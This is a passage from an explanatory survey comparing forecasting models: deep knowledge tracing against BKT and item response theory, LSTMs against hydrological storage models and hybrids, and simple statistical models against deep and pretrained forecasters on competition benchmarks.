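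In another test, Ding and Larson mixed each skill's exercises in with those of other skills, keeping the order within each skill. This doesn't affect classic BKT, but DKT's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on one version of Assistments and from 0.70 to 0.67 on the 2014–15 data. They regard DKT's dependence on recent answers as undesirable. But if a distracted student does make several mistakes in a row, the shuffling destroyed useful information, and a good forecaster should become less accurate.

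They also left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the final layer. This lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.79 on the same version of Assistments, and by 0.02 or 0.03 on each of the six data sets. A random recurrent network still keeps a fading trace of recent answers on all skills, which is enough to estimate recency and ability. This result agrees with Khajah and colleagues' view that DKT did not succeed by discovering new representations.

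DKT sometimes makes odd predictions. Ding and Larson observed a correct answer lowering its predictions for many skills. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that DKT, though accurate on recorded data, often gives inconsistent skill predictions when a tutoring system uses it live.

Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, give a more favourable reading. Item response theory is the standard statistical theory of tests. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, predicts a right answer from a student's ability $\theta$ minus the exercise's difficulty $b$. DKT's final layer has a similar form:

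$$\text{Rasch: } P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \text{DKT: } P(\text{right on } j) = \sigma(w_j^\top h_t + b_j)$$

The hidden vector $h_t$ acts as a 200-dimensional ability that changes over time, $w_j$ sets how much exercise $j$ draws on each dimension, and $b_j$ is the exercise's easiness. This comparison explains the model's form, but it doesn't show whether any of the 200 dimensions corresponds to a topic such as fractions or percentages. Vie and Kashima also found that a simpler final stage could predict better.

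### Pulling the LSTM towards item response theory

Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *RegKT*, which they first presented at a workshop in July 2025, try to attach such a label during training. They fit a Rasch model to the training students, which gives each student one fixed ability $\theta$. The recurrent network then gets a second output, $v_t$, a weighted sum of the hidden vector, and the training loss gets a penalty for the distance between its last value and $\theta$:

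$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \epsilon \,\big(v_{\text{last}} - \theta\big)^2$$

(Absolute distance is an alternative.) With $\epsilon$ = 0, this is DKT. A larger $\epsilon$ forces the hidden vector to keep the student's ability in a form that a linear formula can extract.

The penalty raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.772 on a small Assistments sample and by 0.003 to 0.020 on four other data sets. The Rasch model alone scored well below both RegKT and DKT on all five. Girard and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. This fits their simulations, where the penalty helped most when a simple model had generated the data. They chose the settings by grid search and give no error bars, and RegKT has one more setting to tune than DKT, so the smallest gains may mean little.

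The ability $v_t$ has a unit, since one extra point in the Rasch model multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A teacher could plot it over time, but it is read from the hidden vector $h_t$, like a probe trained along with the network. The model predicts from $h_t$, not $v_t$, so a teacher who thinks a student is better than the estimate can't raise $v_t$ to get new predictions. The target for $v_t$ is also an ability that never changes, although the model is meant to follow learning.

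Hybrids with an explicit state avoid the first of these problems. Pradhan and colleagues mention BKTransformer, a 2025 model in which a Transformer supplies the parameters of BKT, much as DeepState's LSTM does for a linear model. The probability of mastery still determines the prediction.

### Mastery estimates and decisions

A latent state called "mastery" can still be a poor measure of mastery. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, compared estimates from BKT and DKT with results on a test that 598 sixth-grade students took after practising decimals in a tutoring program. For BKT they used the final probability of mastery. DKT has no such quantity, so they averaged its predicted probabilities over all the exercises a student had attempted for each skill.

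| Correlation with the later test | Ordering decimals | Number line | Sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final mastery | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged predictions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, averaged predictions | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DKT, averaged predictions | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

DKT's average was significantly better than BKT's mastery estimate on two of the four skills and about equal on addition. Most of the improvement came from averaging, which also helped BKT on those two skills and made PFA as good as DKT. After enough practice, most students reach high mastery within the program, so their final estimates barely differ, but the average still reflects how much they struggled along the way.

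Tutoring systems also use these numbers to decide when a student can move on. The common rule is to wait until BKT's probability of mastery reaches 0.95, which the student in the worked example would reach after three right answers in a row. A neural model instead predicts the chance that the next answer will be right. With a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10, a mastery probability of 0.80 corresponds to a 0.76 chance of a right answer. Certain mastery corresponds to only 0.90, so a rule that required a 0.95 chance of a right answer would never let this student move on.

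In Meng and colleagues' comparison on Assistments, 89% of student–skill records advanced under BKT at a threshold of 0.80, but only 11% did under DKT. Those two models also differ greatly in accuracy. PFA and SAINT have similar AUCs, 0.709 and 0.713, yet 33% of records advanced under PFA and 7% under SAINT. Both predict the next answer, so a difference in what they estimate can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the exponential average, with a gain of 0.3, that Meng and colleagues applied only to the neural models. This smoothing delays when a rising prediction reaches the threshold.

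The pattern reversed on DBE-KT22, where every record advanced under the neural models, compared with 56% under PFA. Meng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold again whenever a platform changes its model, and checking which students the threshold holds back. In some of their settings, records from the students with the strongest earlier results were up to 3.26 times as likely to reach the threshold as those from the weakest.

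## River flow: LSTMs, water-storage models and hybrids of the two

The LSTM's lead was clearer and lasted longer in river-flow prediction than in knowledge tracing, where much of it disappeared once researchers added the patterns that the simpler models had left out. The river-flow task is to calculate a river's daily flow from the weather over its catchment, the area that drains to the gauge. Most comparisons don't give the models past flow, so the models can also be used on rivers without a gauge. The LSTM was compared with water-storage models that hydrologists had refined for decades.

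### Water stores as a latent state

HBV, a Swedish model from the 1970s, is one of the best-known storage models. *Beware of complexity bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) describes a version with five stores: snowpack, meltwater held in the snow, soil moisture, and an upper and a lower underground store. The amounts of water in these stores are the latent state, each measured in millimetres averaged over the catchment. Fifteen parameters control how water moves between the stores.

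Two of the rules show how it works. Let $w_t$ be the day's rain and meltwater, $S_t$ the water in the soil, $S_{\max}$ the soil's capacity and $G_t$ the water in the lower store. Then

$$\text{water passing through the soil} = w_t \left( \frac{S_t}{S_{\max}} \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{slow flow to the river} = k\, G_t$$

With a capacity of 200 mm and β = 2, a 20 mm storm on soil that holds 100 mm sends 5 mm onward, and the soil keeps the rest. If the soil already holds 180 mm, the same storm sends 16 mm onward. If the lower store holds 100 mm and k is 0.02 per day, it releases 2 mm on the first day and takes about 34 days to halve without new water. A hydrologist can judge whether such values of capacity, β and k suit a chalk valley or a rocky hillside.

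HBV is like a state space model without the noise. Given the weather and the parameters, the stores follow a single path, so the model has no Q, R or variance. It also has no update step. HBV uses observed flow only to fit its parameters (calibration), so if the gauge shows twice the simulated flow today, tomorrow's simulation does not change. The transition is nonlinear and conserves water, so every millimetre of rain must evaporate, reach the river or stay in a store.

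### One LSTM for hundreds of rivers

Hydrologists usually score these models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the squared error with the flow's variation around its mean $\bar y$:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean flow scores 0. A score of 0.75 means the typical error is half the flow's standard deviation.

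In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors* (2019), Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 US catchments. Its inputs were daily weather and fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil, slope and climate. The same group later warned against training an LSTM on a single river. The table gives median scores over the 447 catchments for which all the models had results. HBV, mHM, SAC-SMA and VIC are established hydrological models.

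| Model | Fitted to | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, average of several networks | All catchments together | 0.758 |
| LSTM whose input gate depends only on the attributes | All catchments together | 0.742 |
| HBV, best calibration | Each catchment separately | 0.676 |
| mHM | Each catchment separately | 0.666 |
| SAC-SMA | Each catchment separately | 0.603 |
| mHM | All catchments together | 0.527 |
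| VIC | All catchments together | 0.307 |

In a typical catchment, the LSTM's squared error is about a quarter lower than that of the best version of HBV. The LSTM was the most accurate of the models compared, even though it was trained on all the catchments at once, which made mHM much less accurate when it was fitted that way.

A second paper, *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* by Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, divided the 531 catchments into groups and predicted flow in each group with an LSTM trained only on the others. Upstream Tech (2019), the employer of one of the authors, reports median scores of 0.69 for the LSTM, 0.64 for SAC-SMA and 0.58 for the US National Water Model. The LSTM had no flow data from the rivers it predicted, while SAC-SMA was calibrated on 15 years of data from each.

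Pooling helps partly because floods are rare. A flood that comes once in ten years appears once or twice in a 15-year record, but about 800 times in 531 such records, though neighbouring rivers may flood in the same storm. The catchments also differ from one another, so the network can learn how clay soil or a steep slope changes the response to rain and apply this elsewhere. The result on unseen catchments supports this explanation, since the network had only their attributes and weather to work from. A storage model fitted to many catchments needs a rule for turning attributes into parameters, and hydrologists usually had to choose the form of that rule themselves.

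The size of the LSTM's lead depends on the set-up. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) cites 0.821 as the best published LSTM score on the 531 catchments, obtained by averaging ten networks that received three weather datasets at once. It also gives SAC-SMA a score of 0.705, well above the 0.603 in the table. The weather data, calibration and catchments differ between these comparisons, but the LSTM scored higher in all of them.

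### A network that sets the storage parameters

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, kept HBV's stores and used an LSTM to set its parameters. As in DeepState, gradients pass through the state model to the network, so training needs only observed flow. In some versions, the network changes one or both of the parameters β and γ every day. The parameter γ controls how evaporation falls as the soil dries.

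They trained on 671 US catchments and tested on 15 later years. Besides the flow score, the table gives correlations with two outside estimates: the share of flow that comes from groundwater, compared across catchments, and satellite-based evaporation, compared over time.

| Model | Median NSE for flow | Groundwater share | Evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HBV, parameters from the network | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
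| Modified HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Modified HBV, β changes daily | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| Modified HBV, γ changes daily | 0.712 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
| Modified HBV, both change daily | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.848 |
| LSTM | 0.72 | none | none |

The hybrid is nearly as accurate as the LSTM. With another weather dataset, the gap was slightly wider, with the hybrid scoring 0.732 and the LSTM 0.748. The hybrid also outputs snow, soil water, groundwater and evaporation, none of which it was trained on.

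The outside checks are only moderately strong. The groundwater share comes from a filter applied to the flow record, so it isn't independent of the data that trained the model. The satellite product is itself a model estimate, and any reasonable model will show more evaporation in summer. A better flow score also doesn't always come with better results on the checks. Letting β change daily improved the flow score but lowered the correlation for groundwater, and the change that raised the flow score from 0.628 to 0.694 left the evaporation score the same.

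Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, adds that this hybrid runs sixteen copies of HBV in parallel and averages them. Xia attributes most of the improvement to the averaging, citing a 2026 result by Poudel and Steinschneider in which sixteen copies with constant parameters scored 0.71 and a single copy scored 0.63. Using sixteen copies also makes the parameters harder to interpret, because the model has sixteen values for the soil's capacity instead of one.

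### Good scores from a wrong structure

Feng and colleagues warned that if too many parameters change daily, the model may turn back into a kind of LSTM. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, tested this on 669 British catchments by pairing the network with storage models that were plainly wrong. One had a single store. Another, called "NonSense", sent water through the slow groundwater stores before the soil. The sensible model was SHM, which has eight parameters and is closely related to HBV.

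| Storage structure | NSE, constant parameters | NSE, LSTM sets parameters daily | Correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | none | 0.87 | 0.90, with a probe |

With daily parameters, the single store predicted flow slightly better than SHM did, and even the nonsense structure beat a properly calibrated SHM. This can happen because the single store releases its content divided by a recession time, which the network can set anywhere from 1 to 500 days. If the store holds 100 mm, a recession time of 50 days gives a flow of 2 mm a day, and one of 10 days gives 10 mm a day. The network can therefore produce almost any flow between 0.2 and 100 mm a day by choosing that day's recession time, and the store does little except track how much water is left. Even that tracking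 is less strict because a second parameter can scale evaporation by up to 1.5.

A good flow score therefore doesn't show that the stores are right. The soil moisture scores in this test don't show it either, because all three structures agree about equally well with ERA5-Land, the soil data behind Lees and colleagues' probe. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute this to soil moisture largely following the weather, which every model receives as input. The same reason applies to the probe.

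The parameters themselves are a better warning sign that the model's structure is missing processes. In one catchment they rose and fell with the seasons, which is physically plausible. In another, where the network had raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90, they changed sharply from day to day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a perfect structure would need no daily changes, so rapid ones suggest that the network is compensating for the missing processes.

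Requiring a model to conserve water can also make its forecasts worse. The hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments and the LSTM in only 3. Most of those 44 were also among SHM's worst catchments, which suggests faulty weather data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that misses a fifth of the rain, but a model that conserves water can't.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's one remaining advantage over the LSTM is that it gives access to quantities the hybrid wasn't trained on, and that probing the LSTM provides some of these too. Later work has changed this conclusion little. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) finds that hybrids and LSTMs perform similarly on extreme events. Xia cites a 2026 study by Álvarez Chaves and colleagues in which the storage structure contributed little on British data and sometimes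 made the network's task harder.

### Using fresh gauge readings

None of these models uses yesterday's flow, although many rivers have a gauge that reports it. A Kalman filter would use the reading to correct the stores. Suppose the lower store holds an estimated 100 mm with a standard deviation of 20 mm, and k is 0.02, so the expected flow is 2 mm a day. The gauge, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, shows 2.4 mm. The gain is

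$$K = \frac{400 \times 0.02}{0.02^2 \times 400 + 0.04} = 40$$

and the store rises by 40 × 0.4 = 16 mm, to 116 mm. Because this store drains slowly, the correction raises the simulated flow for weeks.

Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022), in *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, applied the same idea to an LSTM's cell vector $c$. With $\hat c$ for the predicted state, $P$ for its variance and $h$ for the rule that turns a state into a flow, the corrected state minimises

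$$J(c) = \frac{(c - \hat c)^2}{P} + \frac{(y - h(c))^2}{R}$$

For a single cell in the milk shop example, the sum to minimize is (c − 10)²/2 + (14 − c)²/2, which is smallest at 12, the Kalman filter's answer. An LSTM's $h$ is nonlinear, so there is no formula for the minimum. Nearing and colleagues instead kept the trained weights fixed and adjusted the cell values from five days earlier by gradient descent until the simulated flow fitted the recent readings. In tuning, they found that the first term didn't help and dropped it, which left a fit to recent flow with no variances in it.

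The alternative was to train a new LSTM with yesterday's flow as an extra input. Both had complete gauge readings in this test on 531 US catchments:

| Method | Median NSE | Flow peaks missed | Error in peak timing (days) | Computing time for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without gauge readings | 0.796 | 35% | 0.26 | under 5 minutes |
| State correction | 0.862 | 25% | 0.44 | about 2 hours |
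| Past flow as an input | 0.879 | 25% | 0.39 | about 30 minutes |

Using past flow as an input was more accurate and took less computation. Both methods detected more peaks but timed them less accurately, because they detected some only after the gauge had recorded them. With readings more than about five days old, the network that received past flow was hardly better than the one without it.

State correction handles gaps in the gauge record more easily, because it can skip the correction on days without a reading, as a Kalman filter does. For the network that takes past flow as an input, Nearing and colleagues filled the gaps with the network's own simulated flow, much as DeepAR does, and added another input to mark where they were. When trained only on complete records, this network could do worse than the plain LSTM if many readings were missing. Withholding half the readings during training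 largely solved this and lowered the score on complete records only slightly, from 0.879 to 0.872.

The network's use of past flow also generalized to new catchments. When a gauge was working at prediction time, the network was generally more accurate in catchments it had not trained on than the plain LSTM was in its own training catchments.

This comparison covers one correction method, and Nearing and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for others. The LSTM state being corrected also has no units. A storage model has no input for past flow, so it has to correct its state, but a hydrologist can interpret a correction of 16 mm to the groundwater store as a change in the amount of water, and can't interpret an adjustment to 128 LSTM cells that way.

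### Poor parameters or missing processes

Storage models may have performed worse than the LSTM because their parameters were badly fitted or because their equations left something out. Two papers from November 2026 examine one explanation each.

Janssen and Yang calibrated HBV separately on 401 US catchments. HBV scored higher on its calibration years than the 2019 LSTM did on unseen years, but HBV's score dropped sharply on unseen years. They suggest that better parameter estimation might close the gap. The comparison favors HBV, since any model looks better on the data it was fitted to, but such a large drop is surprising for a model with 15 parameters fitted to thousands of daily observations.

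Part of their explanation is that HBV's flexibility depends on its parameter values. The snow rules apply only when it is cold enough or when snow is on the ground. If calibration raises the temperature threshold for snow, those rules are active on more days and can fit more of the noise. Janssen and Yang call this complexity bias, and they found that it distorts parameter estimates in simulated data where the true values are known. A calibrated threshold can therefore be wrong for the catchment even though it has a clear unit, degrees Celsius.

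Xia looked for missing processes instead. Starting from a storage model with 11 parameters per catchment, Xia used AI coding agents in a repeated cycle of finding a systematic error, proposing a process from the hydrological literature that could explain it, retraining, and keeping the change if it helped on development data. The resulting model, CaRT⁺, has 14 state variables and 35 parameters per catchment. A network calculates the parameters once from the catchment's attributes, so it can't adjust them each day to compensate for errors.

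The table gives median NSE for single models in 2011–2019. Xia also retested HBV and the hybrid of Feng and colleagues.

| Model | Britain | United States | Britain, unseen catchments | United States, unseen catchments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.632 |
| Hybrid of Feng and colleagues | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.677 |
| CaRT⁺ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.674 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.723 | 0.719 |
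| LSTM, input gate set by attributes | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.722 |

For catchments with training data, the storage model now matches the LSTMs. Averaging three training runs puts the LSTMs ahead again by 0.003 to 0.012, because their runs differ more and averaging cancels more of their error. The search for a structure used British and US data, and Xia adopted one choice, the British snow store, after seeing test results. Development used no Australian data, so Australia is the cleaner test. There CaRT⁺ scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753 for the two LSTMs.

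Much of the LSTM's lead therefore probably came from processes that HBV lacks but a storage model can represent. Removing an added process and retraining the model shows how much that process contributes. In the United States, the changes to evaporation, including a demand that follows the growing season, contributed most. At Costa Beck, an English stream that carries more water than falls on its catchment, the score is 0.33 with the rules for exchanging groundwater with neighbouring areas and −4.2 without them. These scores measure how well the model predicts flow and don't test whether each of the 14 state variables has the right value.

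CaRT⁺ is weakest in dry US catchments that it wasn't trained on. In some of them, most of the rain leaves without reaching the gauge, and the catchment attributes don't show this. A model that conserves water then adds the surplus to its simulated river flow. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, where water drains into limestone, CaRT⁺ simulated 2.7 times the observed volume. The LSTM, which doesn't have to conserve water, simulated 1.5 times the observed volume.

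## Where simple forecasting models keep up with deep ones

A storage model matched the LSTM on rivers, and a regression matched a recurrent network on students' answers, but only after researchers found what the simpler model lacked. Most forecasters start without that knowledge, and forecasting competitions give an idea of what they can expect. The organisers hold back the end of each series and compare many methods on the same unseen values, often with data from several fields.

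### One network per series

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition, whose results came out in 2000. The series were 81 to 126 months long. Each model was fitted to one series, excluding its last 18 months, and then forecast those months.

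They used two scores. The symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 12 crates and sales of 14 give 2/13, or 15.4%. The scaled error (MASE) divides the mean absolute error by that of a seasonal no-change forecast on the historical data. The table shows some of the one-month-ahead results. Its last column gives a normalised squared error on the data used for fitting.

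| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Error on fitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice of components | 7.12% | 0.47 | 2.30 |
| Theta method | 7.23% | 0.48 | 2.36 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25% | 0.49 | 2.38 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.39% | 0.55 | 2.11 |
| No-change forecast, adjusted for season | 8.58% | 0.56 | 3.66 |
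| Simple recurrent network | 9.48% | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| LSTM | 11.67% | 0.72 | 1.84 |

The Theta method, a small extension of exponential smoothing, had won M3. Of the methods in the table, the LSTM had the lowest error on the fitted data and the highest on new data, a clear sign of overfitting. With six hidden entries, it had at least 199 weights but only 63 to 108 observations to learn from. Because computing time was limited, Makridakis and colleagues also used the same LSTM settings for every series. The result is strong evidence against fitting an LSTM to one short series, but it doesn't test an LSTM that learns from many series.

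### Smyl's hybrid and the M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly, with no dates or covariates. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl.

Pooling alone had not been enough. As Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, explain, a network trained across many series tends to average its responses too much, so its forecasts don't fit the individual series closely. The hybrid therefore gives each series its own exponential smoothing and shares one LSTM among all of them. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives these equations for a series with one seasonal cycle of $K$ steps:

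$$l_t = \alpha \frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\, l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+K} = \beta \frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\, s_t$$

$$\hat y_{t+1 \ldots t+h} = \exp\big(\text{NN}(x_t)\big) \odot l_t \odot s_{t+1 \ldots t+h}$$

Here $l_t$ is the level and $s_t$ is a seasonal factor. The network's input $x_t$ consists of a window of recent values and a label for the field the series comes from. The values are first divided by the level and the seasonal factors, then converted to logarithms. The network outputs a vector with one entry for each of the $h$ future steps.

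Suppose the milk shop's level is 10 crates, its Saturday factor is 1.4 and α is 0.5. On Saturday it sells 16.8 crates, which is 12 after dividing by the Saturday factor, so the level rises to 11. If β is 0.1, next Saturday's factor rises to 1.41. For Sunday, with a factor of 0.9, the network outputs 0.02, meaning growth of about 2%, so the forecast is 1.02 × 11 × 0.9 = 10.1 crates.

The smoothing equations have no trend term because the network supplies the trend, which can be nonlinear. Gradient descent reduces the forecast error by fitting the shared LSTM weights together with each series' α, β and starting seasonal factors. A quarterly series has four seasonal factors, so it has six parameters of its own. The final forecast averages the outputs of many such models.

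A user can read the level in crates and see that Sundays sell 10% less than average. But the trend comes from the shared network, and α has a slightly different meaning. It is now the gain that gives the LSTM the most useful inputs, rather than the one that makes exponential smoothing most accurate. The hybrid also has no Q or R, so its state doesn't provide a forecast variance. For prediction intervals, Smyl trained separate networks to output the upper and lower limits.

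The hybrid's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than that of the averaged forecasts of three exponential smoothing methods. This was a large margin, but other entries came close without a recurrent network. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights that another learning algorithm chose. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined mostly statistical approaches. Smyl did find that replacing the recurrent layers with non-recurrent ones made the hybrid worse, so the memory helped within this design.

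### Forty thousand related series

*M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a contest with conditions more favourable to machine learning. Entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales, 30,490 at the most detailed level and the rest totals. The series all came from one retailer, and the organisers supplied prices and a calendar of events.

Machine learning methods won this time, which *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) calls the opposite of what earlier M competitions had found. The most successful were neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

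However, only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model. The winners show what machine learning can achieve on such data, but the results of the other 92.5% are a better guide to what a typical team will get from it. A retailer with fewer products than Walmart also has less data to pool, as did the online shops that Jung and colleagues studied.

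### Linear models against Transformers

By 2023 the deep models in most comparisons were Transformers. Zeng and colleagues (2023) challenged them on long horizons with DLinear, a model that splits a window of past values $x$ into a moving average $m$ and a remainder, and multiplies each by a matrix:

$$\hat y = W_1 m + W_2 (x - m)$$

DLinear computes each forecast as a weighted sum of past values. Yıldırım (2026) recounts in *Superposition Is Not Necessary* that it matched or beat many Transformer forecasters on the standard benchmarks. But a model this simple can still be hard to interpret. With a window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, DLinear's two matrices contain 64,512 weights, none of which represents a level or a slope.

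In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) reran DLinear alongside newer models and gave all of them the same inputs, including calendar covariates. The table shows squared errors on standardised data for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
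| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Linear regression, shared by all series | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| Linear regression, one per series | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Gated recurrent network | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
| Basic Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |

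PatchTST, a Transformer that reads the series in patches, has an error 11% to 20% lower than that of DLinear, the 2023 linear model. But the plain perceptron is within 9% of PatchTST on every dataset and slightly better on solar power. The recurrent network does worse than separate linear regressions on electricity and weather. On weather, those regressions have the lowest squared error in the table but a higher mean absolute error than PatchTST (0.209 against 0.195), so they probably avoid a few large errors and make more small ones.

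Moretti and colleagues trace many published gains to choices that papers treat as details. One is whether a shared model also has a few parameters for each series, as DeepAR does when its label identifies the individual series. In a test with shorter input windows, adding such parameters cut the basic Transformer's error on electricity from 0.151 to 0.136, and that of TimeMixer, a network built from perceptrons, from 0.180 to 0.151. Replacing the Transformer layers with a perceptron or a convolutional network changed the electricity error by less than 1%. A new architecture that includes series-specific parameters can therefore look like an advance over one without them.

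They also removed the attention between series from iTransformer, a model designed around it. The error stayed about the same on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. The experiments cover four datasets and point forecasts only, and the recurrent network's poor result on electricity shows that the architecture can matter too. But Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026) support the main conclusion in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*. They trained a shallow perceptron first on all series together, then on each series separately, and finally on the remaining errors using the other series. The perceptron matched or outperformed recent strong models on nine benchmarks.

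### Complex patterns or better estimates

If simple models do this well, the benchmarks may contain few complex patterns for a deep network to find. Yıldırım looked for signs of such patterns inside PatchTST, using a method from research on language models. Language models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. To find these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time. If the layer holds many overlapping features, a longer list should recover more of them.

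Yıldırım cut PatchTST to a single layer, and the smaller model forecast about as well as the published version on eight benchmarks. Autoencoders then reconstructed the layer's activations from lists of features that ranged from half to four times the size of the layer. When these reconstructions replaced the activations, the forecast error differed by only 0.2% on average between the shortest and longest lists. Multiplying any of the ten most active features by five also barely changed the forecasts.

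This suggests that a model can score well on these benchmarks without a large store of features. The evidence comes from only one small network, and cutting it to a single layer may have removed complex features that a larger network would use. On most datasets, over 90% of the features in the longest list were active at some point, so the argument depends on the features having little effect on the forecasts. Yıldırım also cites two 2026 studies that found interpretable features in much larger pretrained forecasters.

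Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, offer an explanation for why networks ever forecast better than classical models. They cite a 2021 study by Montero-Manso and Hyndman in which, on many benchmarks, networks trained across series forecast better than ARIMA or exponential smoothing but fit the historical data worse. The single-series LSTM in the 2018 comparison did the opposite. A network that had found complex patterns should also fit the history better, so they conclude that its advantage comes from avoiding the overfitting of classical estimates.

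Suppose the milk shop has only 20 days of sales and the right gain is 0.5. Maximum likelihood might give 0.9 because a few large errors happened to come in a row. A network trained on thousands of shops where such a gain is rare would react less strongly, so it would forecast better without using a more complex description of demand.

Montero-Manso and Scharth's own experiments fit this explanation. They trained networks only on artificial series from ARIMA models, exponential smoothing models and mixtures of the two, so the networks had no complex real-world patterns to learn. They tested the networks on eight collections of real yearly and quarterly series, with two scores for each. The network trained on mixtures beat the best model in an established benchmark on 9 of the 16 scores, but on none of the four for tourism. The simulations show that better estimation can be enough for high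 accuracy, but not that it accounts for all of the advantage of networks trained on real data, particularly where covariates matter.

The same method can train a network to estimate a model's parameters. For autoregressive models, which forecast from a weighted sum of past values, the network's estimates had much less bias than the usual estimates. A forecaster could therefore use a network to fit a small model and still have parameters that people can interpret. However, the networks that scored best on real data produced forecasts directly.

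### Pretrained forecasters against ARIMA and exponential smoothing

GIFT-Eval is a common test for pretrained forecasters such as TiRex, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. It contains series from seven domains, at intervals from seconds to years. Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval time series benchmark* describes a first comparison of 17 models, including ARIMA and the Theta method. TiRex took the lead in 2025, and Chronos-2 later set a new best result. Montero-Manso and Scharth report that on GIFT-Eval even a network trained only on simulated seasonal ARIMA series beats AutoARIMA, the standard program for choosing and fitting ARIMA models. They explain that AutoARIMA picks one model and treats its parameters as certain, while the network in effect averages over the models and parameters that could have produced the series.

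The *BOOM leaderboard* directly compares forecasting models on data from monitoring computer systems. Scores are relative to a no-change forecast, which scores 1, and lower is better. The second score, the continuous ranked probability score, covers the whole forecast distribution.

| Model | MASE | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 1.0 | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 |
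| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.726 | 0.451 |
| Time-MoE | 0.806 | 0.649 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.842 | 1.975 |
| VisionTS | 0.991 | 0.675 |

TimesFM's scaled error is 12% lower than AutoARIMA's, and its probability score is 39% lower. Automatic exponential smoothing gives much better point forecasts than the no-change method, but its probability score is nearly twice as high, so its predicted distributions must often be badly wrong. Pretraining alone is not enough, since VisionTS has a worse scaled error than either statistical method and Time-MoE's is only slightly better than theirs. Toto's lead may be smaller elsewhere, because Datadog makes both Toto and the benchmark and specialises in monitoring data.

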